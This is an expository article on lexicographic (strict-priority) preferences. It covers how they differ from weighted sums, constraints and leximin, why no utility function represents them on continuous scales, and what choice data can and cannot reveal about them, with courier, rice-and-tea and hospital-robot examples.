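# Lexicographic preferences over several objectives, and inferring them from choices

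## What it means to rank objectives in strict priority

An agent has lexicographic preferences when it ranks its objectives in strict priority. It compares two options on the most important objective first and prefers whichever does better. It considers the second objective only when the options tie on the first, the third only when they tie on the first two, and so on. The name comes from dictionaries, where "azure" comes before "baby" because of the first letter, whatever letters follow. The agent can be a shopper, a hospital, a public authority or a piece of software. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the idea with Isaac Asimov's three Laws of Robotics. Above all, a robot must not harm humans. It must obey them where that harms nobody, and it may protect itself only where neither duty forbids it.

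Economists, psychologists, marketing researchers and computer scientists have tried to infer such priorities from records of people's choices. This is difficult because several other rules lead to much the same choices.

### Preferences, utility and the ordering itself

A preference relation describes which options an agent ranks at least as high as which others. An agent who ranks *x* at least as high as *y*, but not *y* at least as high as *x*, strictly prefers *x*. An agent who ranks each at least as high as the other is indifferent. Economists usually require preferences to be complete and transitive. Completeness means that the agent can compare any two options. Transitivity means that an agent who ranks *x* at least as high as *y*, and *y* at least as high as *z*, also ranks *x* at least as high as *z*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, everyday preferences are often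 incomplete. This need not be a problem, since a diner who knows that she wants the soup has no reason to rank the other nine dishes.

A utility function gives each option a single number, so that *x* gets at least as high a number as *y* exactly when the agent ranks *x* at least as high as *y*. Machine-learning researchers mostly call it a reward function (Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar, 2022, *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*). When an agent acts step by step, each step usually earns its own reward, and the agent tries to make the total large.

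A lexicographic ordering compares options by their scores on several objectives, ranked from most to least important. The agent prefers whichever option scores higher on the first objective where the two differ. Formally, if *xᵢ* is the score of option *x* on objective *i*, the agent strictly prefers *x* to *y* exactly when there is some objective *i* with *xᵢ* > *yᵢ* and *xⱼ* = *yⱼ* for every *j* < *i*. *A characterization of lexicographic preferences* (Goswami, Mitra and Sen, 2021) uses essentially this definition. The resulting relation is complete and transitive, so it is rational in the economist's sense.

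Suppose a courier firm scores four routes from 0 to 10 on safety and on speed, and puts safety first. Route A scores 9 on safety and 2 on speed, B scores 9 and 4, C scores 8 and 9, and D scores 6 and 10. The firm ranks them B, A, C, D. A and B tie on safety, so B ranks higher because it is faster. C ranks below both because it is one point less safe, even though it is much faster. D is the fastest but ranks last because it is the least safe.

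C's five extra points of speed over B don't affect the choice here. Psychologists and economists call a rule non-compensatory when no gain on a lower objective can make up for a loss on a higher one. Goswami and colleagues trace an exact version of the condition to the economist Peter Fishburn, who in 1975 required that a choice depend only on the pattern of wins and losses across objectives, not on their size. A firm that meets Fishburn's condition and takes B over C must also take a route scoring 1 on safety and 0 on speed over one scoring 0 on safety and 10 on speed, because the pattern is the same.

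### Three rules that resemble it

Other rules also give safety a special place, and they rank the same four routes differently.

| Route | Safety | Speed | Safety strictly first | 6 × safety + speed | Fastest with safety of 8 or more | Leximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 2nd | 3rd (56) | 3rd | 4th |
| B | 9 | 4 | 1st | 1st (58) | 2nd | 3rd |
| C | 8 | 9 | 3rd | 2nd (57) | 1st | 1st |
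| D | 6 | 10 | 4th | 4th (46) | ruled out | 2nd |

Scalarization replaces several objectives with one number, usually a weighted sum. A weight of six on safety correctly selects route B, but it puts C above A because C's seven extra points of speed outweigh one point of safety. A larger weight fixes this. *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (Razzaq, Theurkauf and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for choosing the weight when scores are whole numbers no greater than *M*. With two objectives, the first is multiplied by *M* + 1. With *N* objectives, the multiplier for objective *i* is *M* + 1 raised to the power *N* − *i*. Here the weight on safety is 11, so one point of safety adds 11 to the total while speed can never add more than 10, and the sum reproduces the strict ordering exactly.

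The recipe requires whole-number scores. If the firm awards half points, a route with 8.5 for safety and 10 for speed gets 103.5 under the weight of 11, while B gets 103. In general, the weight must exceed 10 divided by the smallest possible difference in safety scores. On a continuous scale there is no smallest difference, so no weight is large enough. Razzaq and colleagues show that no other single-number formula can represent this ranking either, a result usually credited to the economist Gérard Debreu.

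Engineers use weights to enforce strict priorities where the problem allows it. According to *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026), equivalent weights exist only under particular assumptions, such as when the objectives are linear or convex, or when each one is either met or not met. In *A column-generation approach for an electricity technician routing and scheduling problem* (2026), for example, the weights enforce a hierarchy that was already chosen and are not read as exchange rates between objectives.

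Maximizing one goal under a hard constraint also differs from a strict ordering. The firm might require a safety score of at least 8 and then take the fastest route that qualifies, which is C. Safety beyond 8 then makes no difference, whereas the strict ordering favors safer routes all the way up to the best score available. If the firm requires a 10, no route qualifies and the constrained problem has no solution, but the strict ordering still selects B. Skalse and colleagues call the two kinds of problem "qualitatively different" and see an advantage in the lexicographic kind, because the designer does not have to know beforehand how much safety the environment allows. Razzaq and colleagues draw a similar distinction between two of their route-planning algorithms. The lexicographic one keeps candidates whose value on the first objective is close to the best found so far, so its cutoff shifts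 as the search improves, while the constrained one compares every candidate with a fixed limit.

Hüyük and colleagues, by contrast, treat constraints as a special case of lexicographic objectives. Both positions are defensible. If the top objective is pass or fail ("safety of at least 8"), A, B and C all pass and therefore tie, and C wins because it is the fastest. The two rules differ in whether the top objective comes in degrees.

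Many practical problems mix hard constraints, weighted penalties and strict priorities. Goel, Alimohammadi and Daw (2026), in *ASTOR*, give the example of a hospital manager who must staff every shift but may be unable to grant nurses' wishes to avoid nights or to have consecutive days off. Covering the shifts is a hard constraint. The manager can handle the wishes with weighted penalties, or sort them into priority tiers and minimize the violations in the top tier before considering the next. In the tiered version, Goel and colleagues add up the violations within each tier, so strict priority holds only between tiers and wishes of the same rank still trade off against one another.

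Leximin is the easiest of the three to mistake for the lexicographic ordering, because of its name and because it too compares scores one at a time. It first compares each option's worst score, whichever objective that is for, and moves to the second worst if those tie. The worst scores of A, B, C and D are 2, 4, 8 and 6, so leximin ranks them C, D, B, A. No objective has a fixed priority. Leximin also needs a common scale, to determine whether a 4 for speed is worse than a 6 for safety. The lexicographic ordering does not, so the firm could square all its speed scores without changing the lexicographic ranking. Goswami and colleagues examine a similar rule, "lexi-max", which also orders attributes by magnitude and ignores which attribute is which, and find that it violates Fishburn's condition.

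### Thresholds and changing priorities

The strict rule looks least reasonable when options differ only slightly on the top objective. If safety ranks first, a slightly safer route beats one that is twice as fast. Goswami and colleagues say most of the case against non-compensatory rules comes from comparisons like this. They see much less of a problem when options differ by large steps, as smartphone models often do.

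A common variant therefore adds a threshold and treats any smaller difference on an objective as a tie. The psychologist Amos Tversky proposed such a rule in 1969 under the name lexicographic semiorder. Unlike the strict rule, it can lead an agent to prefer *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. Razzaq and colleagues observe that when a computer measures objectives on a continuous scale, two candidates almost never tie exactly, so without some tolerance the lower objectives would never affect the choice. With three or more objectives, however, the tolerance can admit a candidate that is slightly worse on the first objective and unusually good on the second. That candidate raises the standard on the second objective, so the true optimum may fail to meet it, and the result on the third objective can be arbitrarily bad.

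Here, "threshold" always means the smallest difference that counts. Some papers use the word differently. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), for example, uses it for a level that an action should reach on each objective, which is closer to a constraint, and the choice of level "may be somewhat arbitrary".

In the other common variant, the order of the lower objectives depends on how the higher ones turn out. For example, a firm that ranks safety first might put speed before cost on its safest routes and cost before speed on the rest. Hüyük and colleagues cite work that represents such priorities as trees, with a branch for each outcome.

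### What the choices look like

Four kinds of record come up again and again in attempts to recover priorities from behaviour.

If a buyer chooses according to some preference, her purchase shows that she ranks the item she bought at least as high as everything else she could have had. It doesn't show how she ranks the rejected items among themselves. Economists call this reasoning revealed preference, and inferring a whole ranking this way takes a lot of data. According to the lecture notes *Choice, Preferences and Utility*, the standard theorem requires choices from every set of two and every set of three options. That makes ten sets for the four routes and 1,330 for twenty, far more than a shop's records are likely to contain.

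In a pairwise comparison, a person chooses between two options. Hüyük and colleagues work with data of this type, recorded as counts of how often each option won against each other option. Each option in a pair may win some of the time, either because one person is inconsistent or because the data pool several people who disagree. Ranking sixteen products from best to worst gives the results of 120 pairwise comparisons at once, but a ranking cannot contain a cycle, even if the person's separate judgments would have.

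Demonstrations record an agent acting in a situation that researchers usually model as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to another, and rewards. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Under Skalse and colleagues' definition of strict priorities, the agent finds the policies with the highest expected total of the first reward, then chooses among them one with the highest expected total of the second. Because the priorities apply to totals, a single action can appear to violate them.

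Inferring an agent's reward from its behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. Hüyük and colleagues stress that if the agent acts badly by its own standards, a method that assumes its demonstrations are good will learn the agent's mistakes as though they were goals. An expert who compares pairs of demonstrations can reveal what she wants even when none of them achieves it.

### Two different questions

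A feature of an agent's preferences is identifiable from a given kind of data if an unlimited supply of that data would determine it. Two hypotheses are observationally equivalent if they predict the same choices in the data at hand.

Suppose an observer knows the scores of the four routes and watches the courier firm choose. The firm's choice of B over A reveals little, since B is equally safe and faster, and almost any rule would select it. Its choice of B over C rules out strict priority for speed, leximin, the constraint with its limit at 8, and every weighted sum that counts safety less than five times as much as speed. A choice of A over C raises that minimum weight to seven. A weight of 11 is still possible, and no further choices can distinguish it from strict priority for safety if the scores are whole numbers from 0 to 10, because the two are observationally equivalent on such data.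 Scores in half points can narrow the range slightly. If the firm takes B over a route scoring 8.5 for safety and 10 for speed, the weight must be more than 12. Choices of this sort raise the lower limit on the weight but never impose an upper one. Choices between all pairs on a continuous scale would identify strict priority, since every weight gives the wrong choice for some pair, but any finite set of choices is consistent with some sufficiently large weight.

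An agent who cares only about safety makes the same choices as the safety-first firm except when two routes are equally safe, so we cannot tell them apart from data without ties. Goswami and colleagues report that this ambiguity has come up in surveys of people. They suggest testing whether a person strictly prefers more of each attribute when everything else is equal.

Whether an agent has strict priorities is a separate question from what order it holds them in, and the second is often much easier to answer. If we assume the courier firm follows some strict order over safety and speed, its single choice of B over C shows that safety comes first. But finding the order that best fits the choices doesn't show that the priorities are strict. Suppose the firm actually uses the weighted sum with a weight of six on safety, and its choices are given to a method that assumes strict priorities and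 searches only for their order. Safety first fits five of the six possible pairs, and speed first fits two. The method will return "safety first" with a respectable score, even though the firm would trade a point of safety for seven points of speed.

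## A consumer who always wants more of the first good

The textbook example of lexicographic preferences is a consumer choosing between bundles of two goods that come in continuous amounts. Suppose the goods are rice, measured in kilograms, and tea, measured in units of 100 grams. She always prefers the bundle with more rice and considers the tea only when the amounts of rice are exactly equal. If (5, 1) stands for five kilograms of rice and one unit of tea, she prefers (5, 2) to (5, 1), but she prefers (5.001, 0) to both, because no amount of tea makes up for having less rice.

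She is never indifferent between two different bundles, because if they contain the same amount of rice, she prefers the one with more tea. A utility function for her would therefore have to give every bundle a different number. Some preferences allow this. *The lexicographic method in preference theory* (Mandler, 2020) uses a generalization of mappings discovered by Georg Cantor to construct preferences that rank every pair of bundles strictly and still have a utility function. But no assignment of numbers can match this consumer's ranking.

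### Why no single number works

On a continuous scale, no weighted sum can represent her ordering, and the proof below shows that no other formula can either. The proof follows Dean's lecture slides *Utility Maximization 2* and begins by supposing that some utility function *u* does represent her ordering.

1. Take any amount of rice *a*. She prefers (*a*, 2) to (*a*, 1), so *u*(*a*, 2) is greater than *u*(*a*, 1). The two numbers are the ends of an interval, which may be very short but has some length.
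2. Take a larger amount of rice *b*. She prefers (*b*, 1) to (*a*, 2), so *u*(*b*, 1) is greater than *u*(*a*, 2). The interval for *b* therefore lies wholly above the interval for *a*, and no two amounts of rice have overlapping intervals.
3. Every interval on the number line contains a rational number, meaning a fraction of two whole numbers. Pick one from each interval. Since the intervals don't overlap, different amounts of rice get different fractions.
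4. There are too few fractions for this. One can put all the positive fractions in a single list by writing down those whose numerator and denominator add up to 2, then 3, then 4, and then slot in zero and the negatives. No list contains all the real numbers. Given any list of decimals, one can write a new decimal that differs from the first entry in its first digit, from the second entry in its second digit, and so on. Step 3 is therefore impossible, and *u* cannot exist.

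The intervals don't overlap, and those for amounts of rice between 0 and 1 kilogram all have to fit between *u*(0, 1) and *u*(1, 2). If that stretch is 10 units long, at most 10 of the intervals can be 1 unit long or more, at most 100 can be 0.1 or more, and so on. Counting in this way eventually reaches every interval that has any length, so those intervals fit in a list and nearly all amounts of rice are left without one. For these amounts, a single number that keeps track of the rice has to ignore the difference in tea and be the same for (*a*, 1) and (*a*, 2).

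The proof uses just two amounts of tea, so it still holds if tea is sold in only two sizes. But if rice is sold in whole kilograms, the formula *x* + *y*/(1 + *y*) represents her ordering, where *x* is kilograms of rice and *y* is units of tea, because the tea term rises with the amount of tea but never reaches 1. The same formula works if *x* counts whole grams. Shop scales have a smallest step, so the impossibility depends on the idealization that rice comes in continuous amounts, and it is not an objection to strict priorities over goods that come in packets.

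### Debreu's theorem and the condition that fails

Debreu published the non-existence result in 1954, together with a theorem about when a utility function does exist. For bundles of goods, he showed that any complete, transitive and continuous preference has a utility function, and indeed a continuous one. Continuity here means that strict preferences survive small enough changes. If an agent prefers *x* to *y*, she also prefers every bundle sufficiently close to *x* to every bundle sufficiently close to *y*. (A related axiom about gambles has the same name.)

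The rice-first ordering is complete and transitive, but it isn't continuous. She prefers every bundle in the sequence (5.1, 0), (5.01, 0), (5.001, 0), ... to (5, 1). The sequence converges to (5, 0), but she prefers (5, 1) to (5, 0).

Dean's proof of a simple version of the theorem shows where this causes a problem. He starts with the bundles in which both amounts are fractions. He can list these bundles and assign them utilities one at a time, because there is always room for another number between those already used. Every other bundle then gets the least upper bound of the utilities of the listed bundles that are worse than it. This works with continuous preferences, because whenever one bundle is better than another, there are listed bundles ranked between them. The method fails for the rice-first consumer. No listed bundle contains exactly √2 kilograms of rice, since √2 is not a fraction,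 so (√2, 1) and (√2, 2) are better than exactly the same listed bundles. They therefore get the same utility, even though she prefers the second.

Preferences that aren't continuous can still have a utility function, since Debreu's conditions are sufficient but not necessary. For example, suppose a shopper's utility is rice plus tea, with a bonus of 10 if she has at least one kilogram of rice. Her preferences have a utility function, but they aren't continuous because they jump at one kilogram. The exact requirement, which Mandler credits to Garrett Birkhoff and Debreu, is a countable order-dense set. This is a list of bundles such that whenever the agent prefers *x* to *y*, some bundle on the list ranks no higher than *x* and no lower than *y*. For the rice-first consumer, any bundle that ranks between (*a*, 2) and (*a*, 1) must contain exactly *a* kilograms of rice. The list would need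 a separate bundle for every *a*, which is impossible because there are uncountably many values of *a*.

Two numbers are enough to represent this consumer's preferences if we compare them in order, first the amount of rice and then the amount of tea. Mandler names such representations after the economist John Chipman, who showed in 1960 that every preference has one if the sequence of utilities can be as long as needed. Melvin Hausner had already used ordered lists of numbers to represent preferences over gambles.

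### When weights are enough

When there are finitely many attributes, each with finitely many levels, a single numerical score can always represent lexicographic preferences. Suppose the consumer is choosing between packets of tea that may or may not be organic, fair trade and loose-leaf, and that she ranks the attributes in that order. If the attributes have weights of 4, 2 and 1, the eight possible packets get different scores, from 0 to 7, that match her order of preference. A packet that is only organic scores 4, while one that is fair trade and loose-leaf but not organic scores 3.

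For yes-or-no attributes, each weight must exceed the sum of all later ones. Weights of 3, 2 and 1 put the attributes in the right order but fail this condition, since the organic packet would tie with the one that has the other two attributes. With weights of 5, 4 and 3, the organic packet would lose. Where attributes have more levels, the gain from the smallest step on one attribute must exceed the largest combined gain from all later attributes. Razzaq and colleagues' weights, which are powers of *M* + 1 where *M* is the top score, satisfy this condition. For three yes-or-no attributes, *M* is 1 and the weights are 4, 2 and 1.

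Weights of 100, 10 and 1 give the same ranking as 4, 2 and 1, so the choices put no upper limit on the first weight, as with the courier firm's routes. If a researcher fitted a weighted sum to these choices and reported that the consumer values organic tea four times as much as loose-leaf tea, the factor of four would be an artifact of the fitting method.

A utility function can represent lexicographic preferences even over an infinite number of yes-or-no attributes. In *A Million Answers to Twenty Questions*, Mandler, Manzini and Mariotti (2008) use weights of 1/3, 1/9, 1/27 and so on, each of which is twice the sum of all the later ones. Weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on would not work, because the weights after the first add up to 1/2, and an option with only the first attribute would tie with an option that has all the others.

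### Choosing by checklist

Mandler and colleagues need those weights for a more general result about people who choose by going through a checklist of desirable properties. Their example is a buyer at a used-car lot who states a maximum price, then asks for a manual gearbox, then for a sports car, then for an Italian one. At each step the buyer discards the cars that lack the property, unless none of the remaining cars has it. Earlier properties take precedence, so a checklist is a lexicographic ordering of yes-or-no attributes.

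Psychologists such as Gerd Gigerenzer and Peter Todd had presented simple rules of this kind as an alternative to maximizing utility, which they considered too demanding for real people. Mandler and colleagues prove that the two methods are nearly equivalent. If a checklist settles every choice in a finite number of steps, its user chooses as though maximizing a utility function, and the weights above give one such function. Conversely, anyone who maximizes a utility function over finite sets of options could make the same choices with a checklist.

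The equivalence is only "nearly" complete because of choices from infinite sets. Suppose someone always picks the largest number from any closed set of numbers between 0 and 1. For some of these sets, a checklist will keep narrowing the candidates without ever reaching her choice. The equivalence is exact if we also accept checklists that close in on the right choice without finishing.

Checklists can also be short. Suppose there are eight options, numbered so that 8 is the best. Three properties are enough to pick the best option from any selection of them: belonging to {8, 7, 6, 5}, then to {8, 7, 4, 3}, then to {8, 6, 4, 2}. Each extra property doubles the number of levels a checklist can distinguish, so twenty properties can distinguish more than a million. Mandler and colleagues concede that the shortest checklist may not be the easiest to use, since its properties may group options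 that nobody would naturally put together.

The consumer in the rice and tea example has no utility function, so she can't be using a checklist that always finishes, even though she compares attributes in strict order. This is because rice requires infinitely many yes-or-no questions. To distinguish every two amounts of rice, she needs a question for each fraction ("at least half a kilogram?", "at least two thirds?"), and all of these must come before any question about tea. If a question about tea came hundredth, it would decide between bundles whose amounts of rice the first 99 questions had failed to separate, and it would sometimes favor the one with less rice. But with infinitely many rice questions first, she would never reach the questions about tea. Mandler allows such longer sequences as mathematical descriptions of a preference, but points out that no agent could work through them.

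The near-equivalence also limits what we can conclude from a checklist that fits someone's choices. The courier firm that scored its routes by six times safety plus speed ranked them B, C, A, D. It could make the same choices by checking three properties: safety of at least 8, then speed of at least 3, then safety of 9. Each property concerns a single attribute and the firm would check them strictly in order, yet it gives up a point of safety for seven points of speed when it chooses C over A. This trade-off is hidden in the order of the checks, which goes from safety to speed and back to safety. A firm with strict priority for safety has to finish checking safety before it considers speed, and a researcher who wants to show strict priorities has to show that the firm does this.

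### What her purchases reveal

An observer in a shop sees much less than the consumer's whole ordering. Suppose she has €12 and rice costs €2 per kilogram. She always prefers more rice, and any money she spent on tea could have bought more rice, so she buys six kilograms of rice and no tea, whether a unit of tea costs €4 or one cent. In general, with a budget of *m* and a rice price of *p*, she buys *m*/*p* kilograms of rice and nothing else.

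A buyer who has no interest in tea makes the same purchases at every budget and every pair of positive prices. Even a complete record of such purchases therefore could not show whether tea is the consumer's second priority or doesn't interest her at all.

Her preference for tea can show up when something stops her from spending everything on rice. If a ration limits her to four kilograms, she has €4 left and spends it on tea. If rice comes only in one-kilogram bags at €2 each and she has €13, she spends the last euro on tea. But a buyer who cared only about rice could do the same without losing anything, since the leftover money can't buy her more rice. The purchase shows only that she likes the tea at least as much as going without it, which is also true of someone who is indifferent to tea.

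### Afriat's theorem

Real purchase records are finite, so they could also fit a third kind of buyer, who would trade rice for tea at the right price. The economist Sydney Afriat proved the central theorem about such records in 1967. Suppose someone buys bundle *x* when bundle *y* would have cost no more. Her purchase reveals that she ranks *x* at least as high as *y*. If *y* would have cost less, and she always wants more of something, it reveals that she strictly prefers *x*. The generalized axiom of revealed preference requires that if a chain of purchases reveals that she ranks *x* at least as high as *y*, no purchase reveals that she strictly prefers *y* to *x*.

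Afriat's theorem, in its modern form, is that any finite record that satisfies this axiom fits a continuous, increasing and concave utility function. (For a single good, concavity means that each extra unit adds no more utility than the one before.) A record that violates the axiom fits no utility function for a buyer who always wants more of something. Afriat's achievement was to get a utility function with those three properties, since finding some complete ranking that agrees with a consistent record is comparatively easy. Dean does that in a few lines with a general theorem about completing partial rankings.

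He did this by giving each purchase *t* a utility number *Uₜ* and a positive number *λₜ*, which works as the value of an extra euro at the time. For every two purchases *s* and *t*, these must satisfy

*Uₛ* ≤ *Uₜ* + *λₜ* × (cost of bundle *s* at the prices of *t* − cost of bundle *t* at the prices of *t*).

Each purchase then gives an estimate of any bundle's utility: *Uₜ* plus *λₜ* times the difference between what the bundle would have cost at the time and what the buyer spent. The utility function assigns the bundle the lowest of these estimates.

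The rice-first consumer makes this easy. Suppose an observer has records of three weeks.

| Week | Budget | Rice (per kg) | Tea (per 100 g) | Tea price ÷ rice price | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €12 | €2 | €4 | 2 | 6 kg of rice |
| 2 | €12 | €3 | €3 | 1 | 4 kg of rice |
| 3 | €10 | €2 | €1 | 0.5 | 5 kg of rice |

Let *Uₜ* be the number of kilograms of rice she bought and *λₜ* be 1 divided by the price of rice. Every inequality then holds with equality. For a bundle of *x* kilograms of rice and *y* units of tea, each week's estimate is *x* plus *y* times that week's ratio of the tea price to the rice price. The lowest estimate is *x* + 0.5*y*. A buyer with this utility function could have made all three purchases, although in week 3 she would have been just as happy with tea. If her utility function were *x* + 0.1*y* instead, buying only rice would have been her unique best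 choice every week.

So the record fits a consumer with strict priorities, a consumer with no interest in tea, and a consumer who would give up 100 grams of rice for 100 grams of tea. Suppose that in week 4 the price of tea falls to 10 cents while rice stays at €2, which makes the price ratio 0.05. If she still buys only rice, that rules out *x* + 0.1*y* but not *x* + 0.01*y*. Any finite record has a lowest price ratio, and any weight on tea below that ratio will fit.

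If the price of tea fell toward zero over an endless series of weeks and the buyer still bought only rice, her choices would rule out all these weights. They would also rule out every other continuous preference under which tea has some value to a buyer who already has rice. If a buyer strictly prefers (6, 1) to (6, 0), then by continuity she also prefers some bundle with one unit of tea and slightly less than six kilograms of rice to (6, 0). Once tea is cheap enough, she can afford that bundle on a budget that would buy six kilograms of rice, so she would no longer spend everything on rice. Buying only rice would still be consistent with not caring about tea at all, which is also a continuous preference.

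### What more data would recover

Purchases are awkward evidence here because the consumer always spends the whole budget on rice. In *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2020) study pairwise comparisons, in which an experimenter can offer any bundles she likes. She offers a subject one pair of options after another, and at each stage finds a preference that agrees with all his choices so far. The question is when these preferences must converge to the subject's actual preference.

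As in Afriat's work, Bob can pick only one option from each pair, so Alice never learns whether he would have been equally happy with the other. If she allowed every conceivable preference, complete indifference between all options would explain anything he did. Chambers and colleagues therefore make several assumptions:

- Bob's preference is complete and continuous. They regard continuity as indispensable and write that without it no finite amount of data would support a meaningful inference.
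- His preference is locally strict. Whenever he ranks *x* at least as high as *y*, there are options as close as you like to *x* and *y* such that he strictly prefers the one near *x*. This rules out thick regions of indifference.
- Alice considers a closed class of locally strict preferences, so that if a sequence of her candidates converges, the limit is also a candidate.
- Her experiments are exhaustive. The options she uses eventually come arbitrarily close to every possible option, and she eventually offers every pair of the options that she uses.

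They give an example of what goes wrong without the third assumption. Suppose Bob prefers larger numbers between 0 and 1, and Alice never offers him exactly 0. She could explain his choices with a utility function that falls steeply from 1 at 0 to 0 at some tiny number, then climbs back to 1. If the dip is close enough to 0, all the numbers she has offered lie on the climbing part. As she collects more data, she can keep moving the dip closer to 0, but her answers then converge to a preference that makes 0 exactly as good as every other number. Bob likes 0 least, and Alice will never correct her error with more data of the same kind.

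Chambers and colleagues show that a simple class of preferences over bundles of goods satisfies their conditions. The class contains every continuous preference that meets a weak form of transitivity and ranks a bundle strictly higher when it has more of every good. If Bob's preference is in this class and Alice's experiments are exhaustive, her answers converge to his preference, whichever candidates she picks along the way.

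The rice-first consumer meets every condition on this list except continuity. She has complete and transitive preferences, strictly prefers more of both goods, and is never indifferent between different bundles. If Alice studied her anyway, Alice's answers would converge to the ranking by rice alone, because the theorem allows only one limit and this ranking meets its requirements. The ranking is continuous and belongs to Alice's class, since a bundle with more of every good has more rice. It also agrees with all the consumer's choices, because she never picks a bundle with less rice.

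Alice therefore wrongly concludes that the consumer cares only about rice. Before that, she may well give tea some weight, for example with the utility function *x* + 0.1*y* and later *x* + 0.01*y*, but the weight shrinks towards zero as the data accumulate. This happens even if her experiments include thousands of pairs with equal amounts of rice and the consumer takes the extra tea every time. Each of those choices is compatible with indifference, so none counts against the ranking by rice alone. Adding the lexicographic ordering to Alice's list of candidates would not solve the problem, since both rankings would fit all the data.

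Chambers and colleagues also analyze a version in which Bob sometimes makes mistakes and Alice draws the options at random. Alice chooses the preference that conflicts with the fewest of his choices. This works as long as Bob is more likely to pick the option he prefers than the other, but they also require that Alice almost never draw a pair that a candidate preference ranks as equal. For the ranking by rice alone, those are the pairs with equal amounts of rice, which are also the only pairs in which the rice-first consumer considers the tea. Evidence about the consumer's second priority would therefore practically never arise in this version.

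An experimenter who suspected strict priorities could offer the consumer such pairs and see how she breaks the ties. Someone who didn't care about tea and picked at random would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of taking the larger amount twenty times in a row. Twenty such choices would therefore be strong evidence that tea matters to her, but this assumes that indifferent people pick at random. Chambers and colleagues make no assumption about how an indifferent person chooses.

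## An agent with one outcome that no reward can offset

The rice-first consumer always knew which bundle she would get, but most agents have to choose between gambles. For example, a hospital robot carries medicine to a ward. If it takes the main corridor, where patients walk, it earns 10 units of reward but has a probability of 0.001 of injuring someone. If it takes a service tunnel, it earns 1 unit, and we assume for now that the tunnel carries no risk. It can also wait at its dock, where it earns nothing and harms nobody. The designer wants the robot to avoid injuries above everything else and to earn as much as it can otherwise. A single reward with a large penalty for injuries can make the robot take the right route in a building she knows, but it can't rank everything the robot might do according to these priorities.

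### The axioms of expected utility

In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out the conditions under which an agent ranks gambles by a single number. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, restate them as four axioms. Two are completeness and transitivity, which now apply to gambles instead of bundles. The other two are specific to gambles:

- Independence. Mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportions, doesn't change which of them ranks higher. If the robot prefers the tunnel to the corridor, it also prefers "heads tunnel, tails dock" to "heads corridor, tails dock".
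- Continuity. If it ranks *p* at least as high as *q*, and *q* at least as high as *r*, there is a probability *α* at which it is indifferent between *q* and a gamble that gives *p* with probability *α* and *r* otherwise.

An agent satisfies all four axioms exactly when it ranks gambles by expected utility. That means we can give each outcome a number, average the numbers using the probabilities as weights, and get the agent's ranking. The numbers are unique once we choose a zero and a unit.

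Continuity lets us find these numbers. Suppose we set the utility of a prompt delivery at 10 and that of no delivery at 0. If the robot is indifferent between a late delivery and a gamble with a 10% chance of a prompt delivery and a 90% chance of none, a late delivery has a utility of 1. Without continuity, there might be no probability of a prompt delivery that makes the robot indifferent.

### An outcome that is worse at any odds

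Shakerinava and colleagues introduce an outcome that is "infinitely bad", which for the robot is injuring a patient. Under their Safety First axiom, if *p* and *q* are any two gambles with no chance of this outcome, the agent must prefer *q* to a gamble that gives the bad outcome with any probability *ε* greater than zero and *p* otherwise. So the robot prefers waiting at its dock to a trip that earns a million units but has a one-in-a-billion chance of injuring a patient.

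The robot's preferences violate continuity. It prefers a prompt delivery to a late one, and a late one to an injury. Continuity therefore requires some gamble between a prompt delivery and an injury that is exactly as good to the robot as a late delivery. But the robot prefers the gamble if the probability of an injury is zero and the late delivery if it is anything above zero, so there is no probability at which the robot is indifferent.

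In 1954, Hausner generalized expected utility by dropping the continuity axiom. As Shakerinava and colleagues state his theorem, an agent satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence exactly when we can assign each outcome a list of numbers such that the agent ranks gambles by comparing their average lists lexicographically. The lists are unique up to a limited family of rescalings. If one number per outcome is enough, continuity also holds and the result is ordinary expected utility.

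The theorem makes strict priority look less like an arbitrary design choice. An agent might depart from a single utility in many ways, such as caring about its worst outcome or wanting a minimum level of safety, but lexicographic comparison is the only departure that keeps the other three axioms. The theorem doesn't determine how long the lists must be. Finite lists are enough for finitely many outcomes, but not for an endless series in which each outcome is infinitely worse than the one before.

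Safety First settles the length. Shakerinava and colleagues keep continuity for gambles that carry no risk of the bad outcome, and prove that two numbers are then enough. A safe outcome gets (0, its ordinary utility) and the bad outcome gets (−1, 0). Averaging gives each gamble a first number equal to minus the probability of an injury, and a second equal to the expected utility from the outcomes without one. The robot's options look like this:

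| Option | Risk of injury | Two-part utility | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnel | 0 | (0, 1) | 1st |
| Dock | 0 | (0, 0) | 2nd |
| Corridor | 0.001 | (−0.001, 9.99) | 3rd |

The Safety First axiom applies only when one gamble is risky and the other is safe, but independence extends it to pairs in which both are risky. Suppose one route has a 0.1% risk of injury and another has 0.2%. Both include a 0.1% chance of the same bad outcome, which independence lets us remove. The first route is then safe, while the second still has a risk of about 0.1%, so the robot prefers the first whatever rewards the two routes offer. If two routes are equally risky, we can remove the whole risk from both, and the robot chooses by reward.

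### Rewards over many steps

A robot that makes many trips needs to know how each step contributes to the whole. Shakerinava and colleagues therefore study a Markov decision process in which the agent observes events instead of receiving rewards, and derive the rewards from its preferences over sequences of events. They add an axiom of memorylessness, under which past events don't change how the agent ranks what may come next, except that after a terminal event it is indifferent between all continuations.

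With this axiom, one can compute the two-part utility backwards from the end. Let *e* be an event, *τ* whatever follows it, *r*(*e*) the reward for the event, and *γ*(*e*) a positive multiplier that plays the role of a discount factor. For an event that isn't terminal,

*u*(*e* then *τ*) = ( *u₁*(*τ*), (1 + *u₁*(*τ*)) × *r*(*e*) + *γ*(*e*) × *u₂*(*τ*) ).

A safe terminal event gets (0, *r*(*e*)) and an injury gets (−1, 0).

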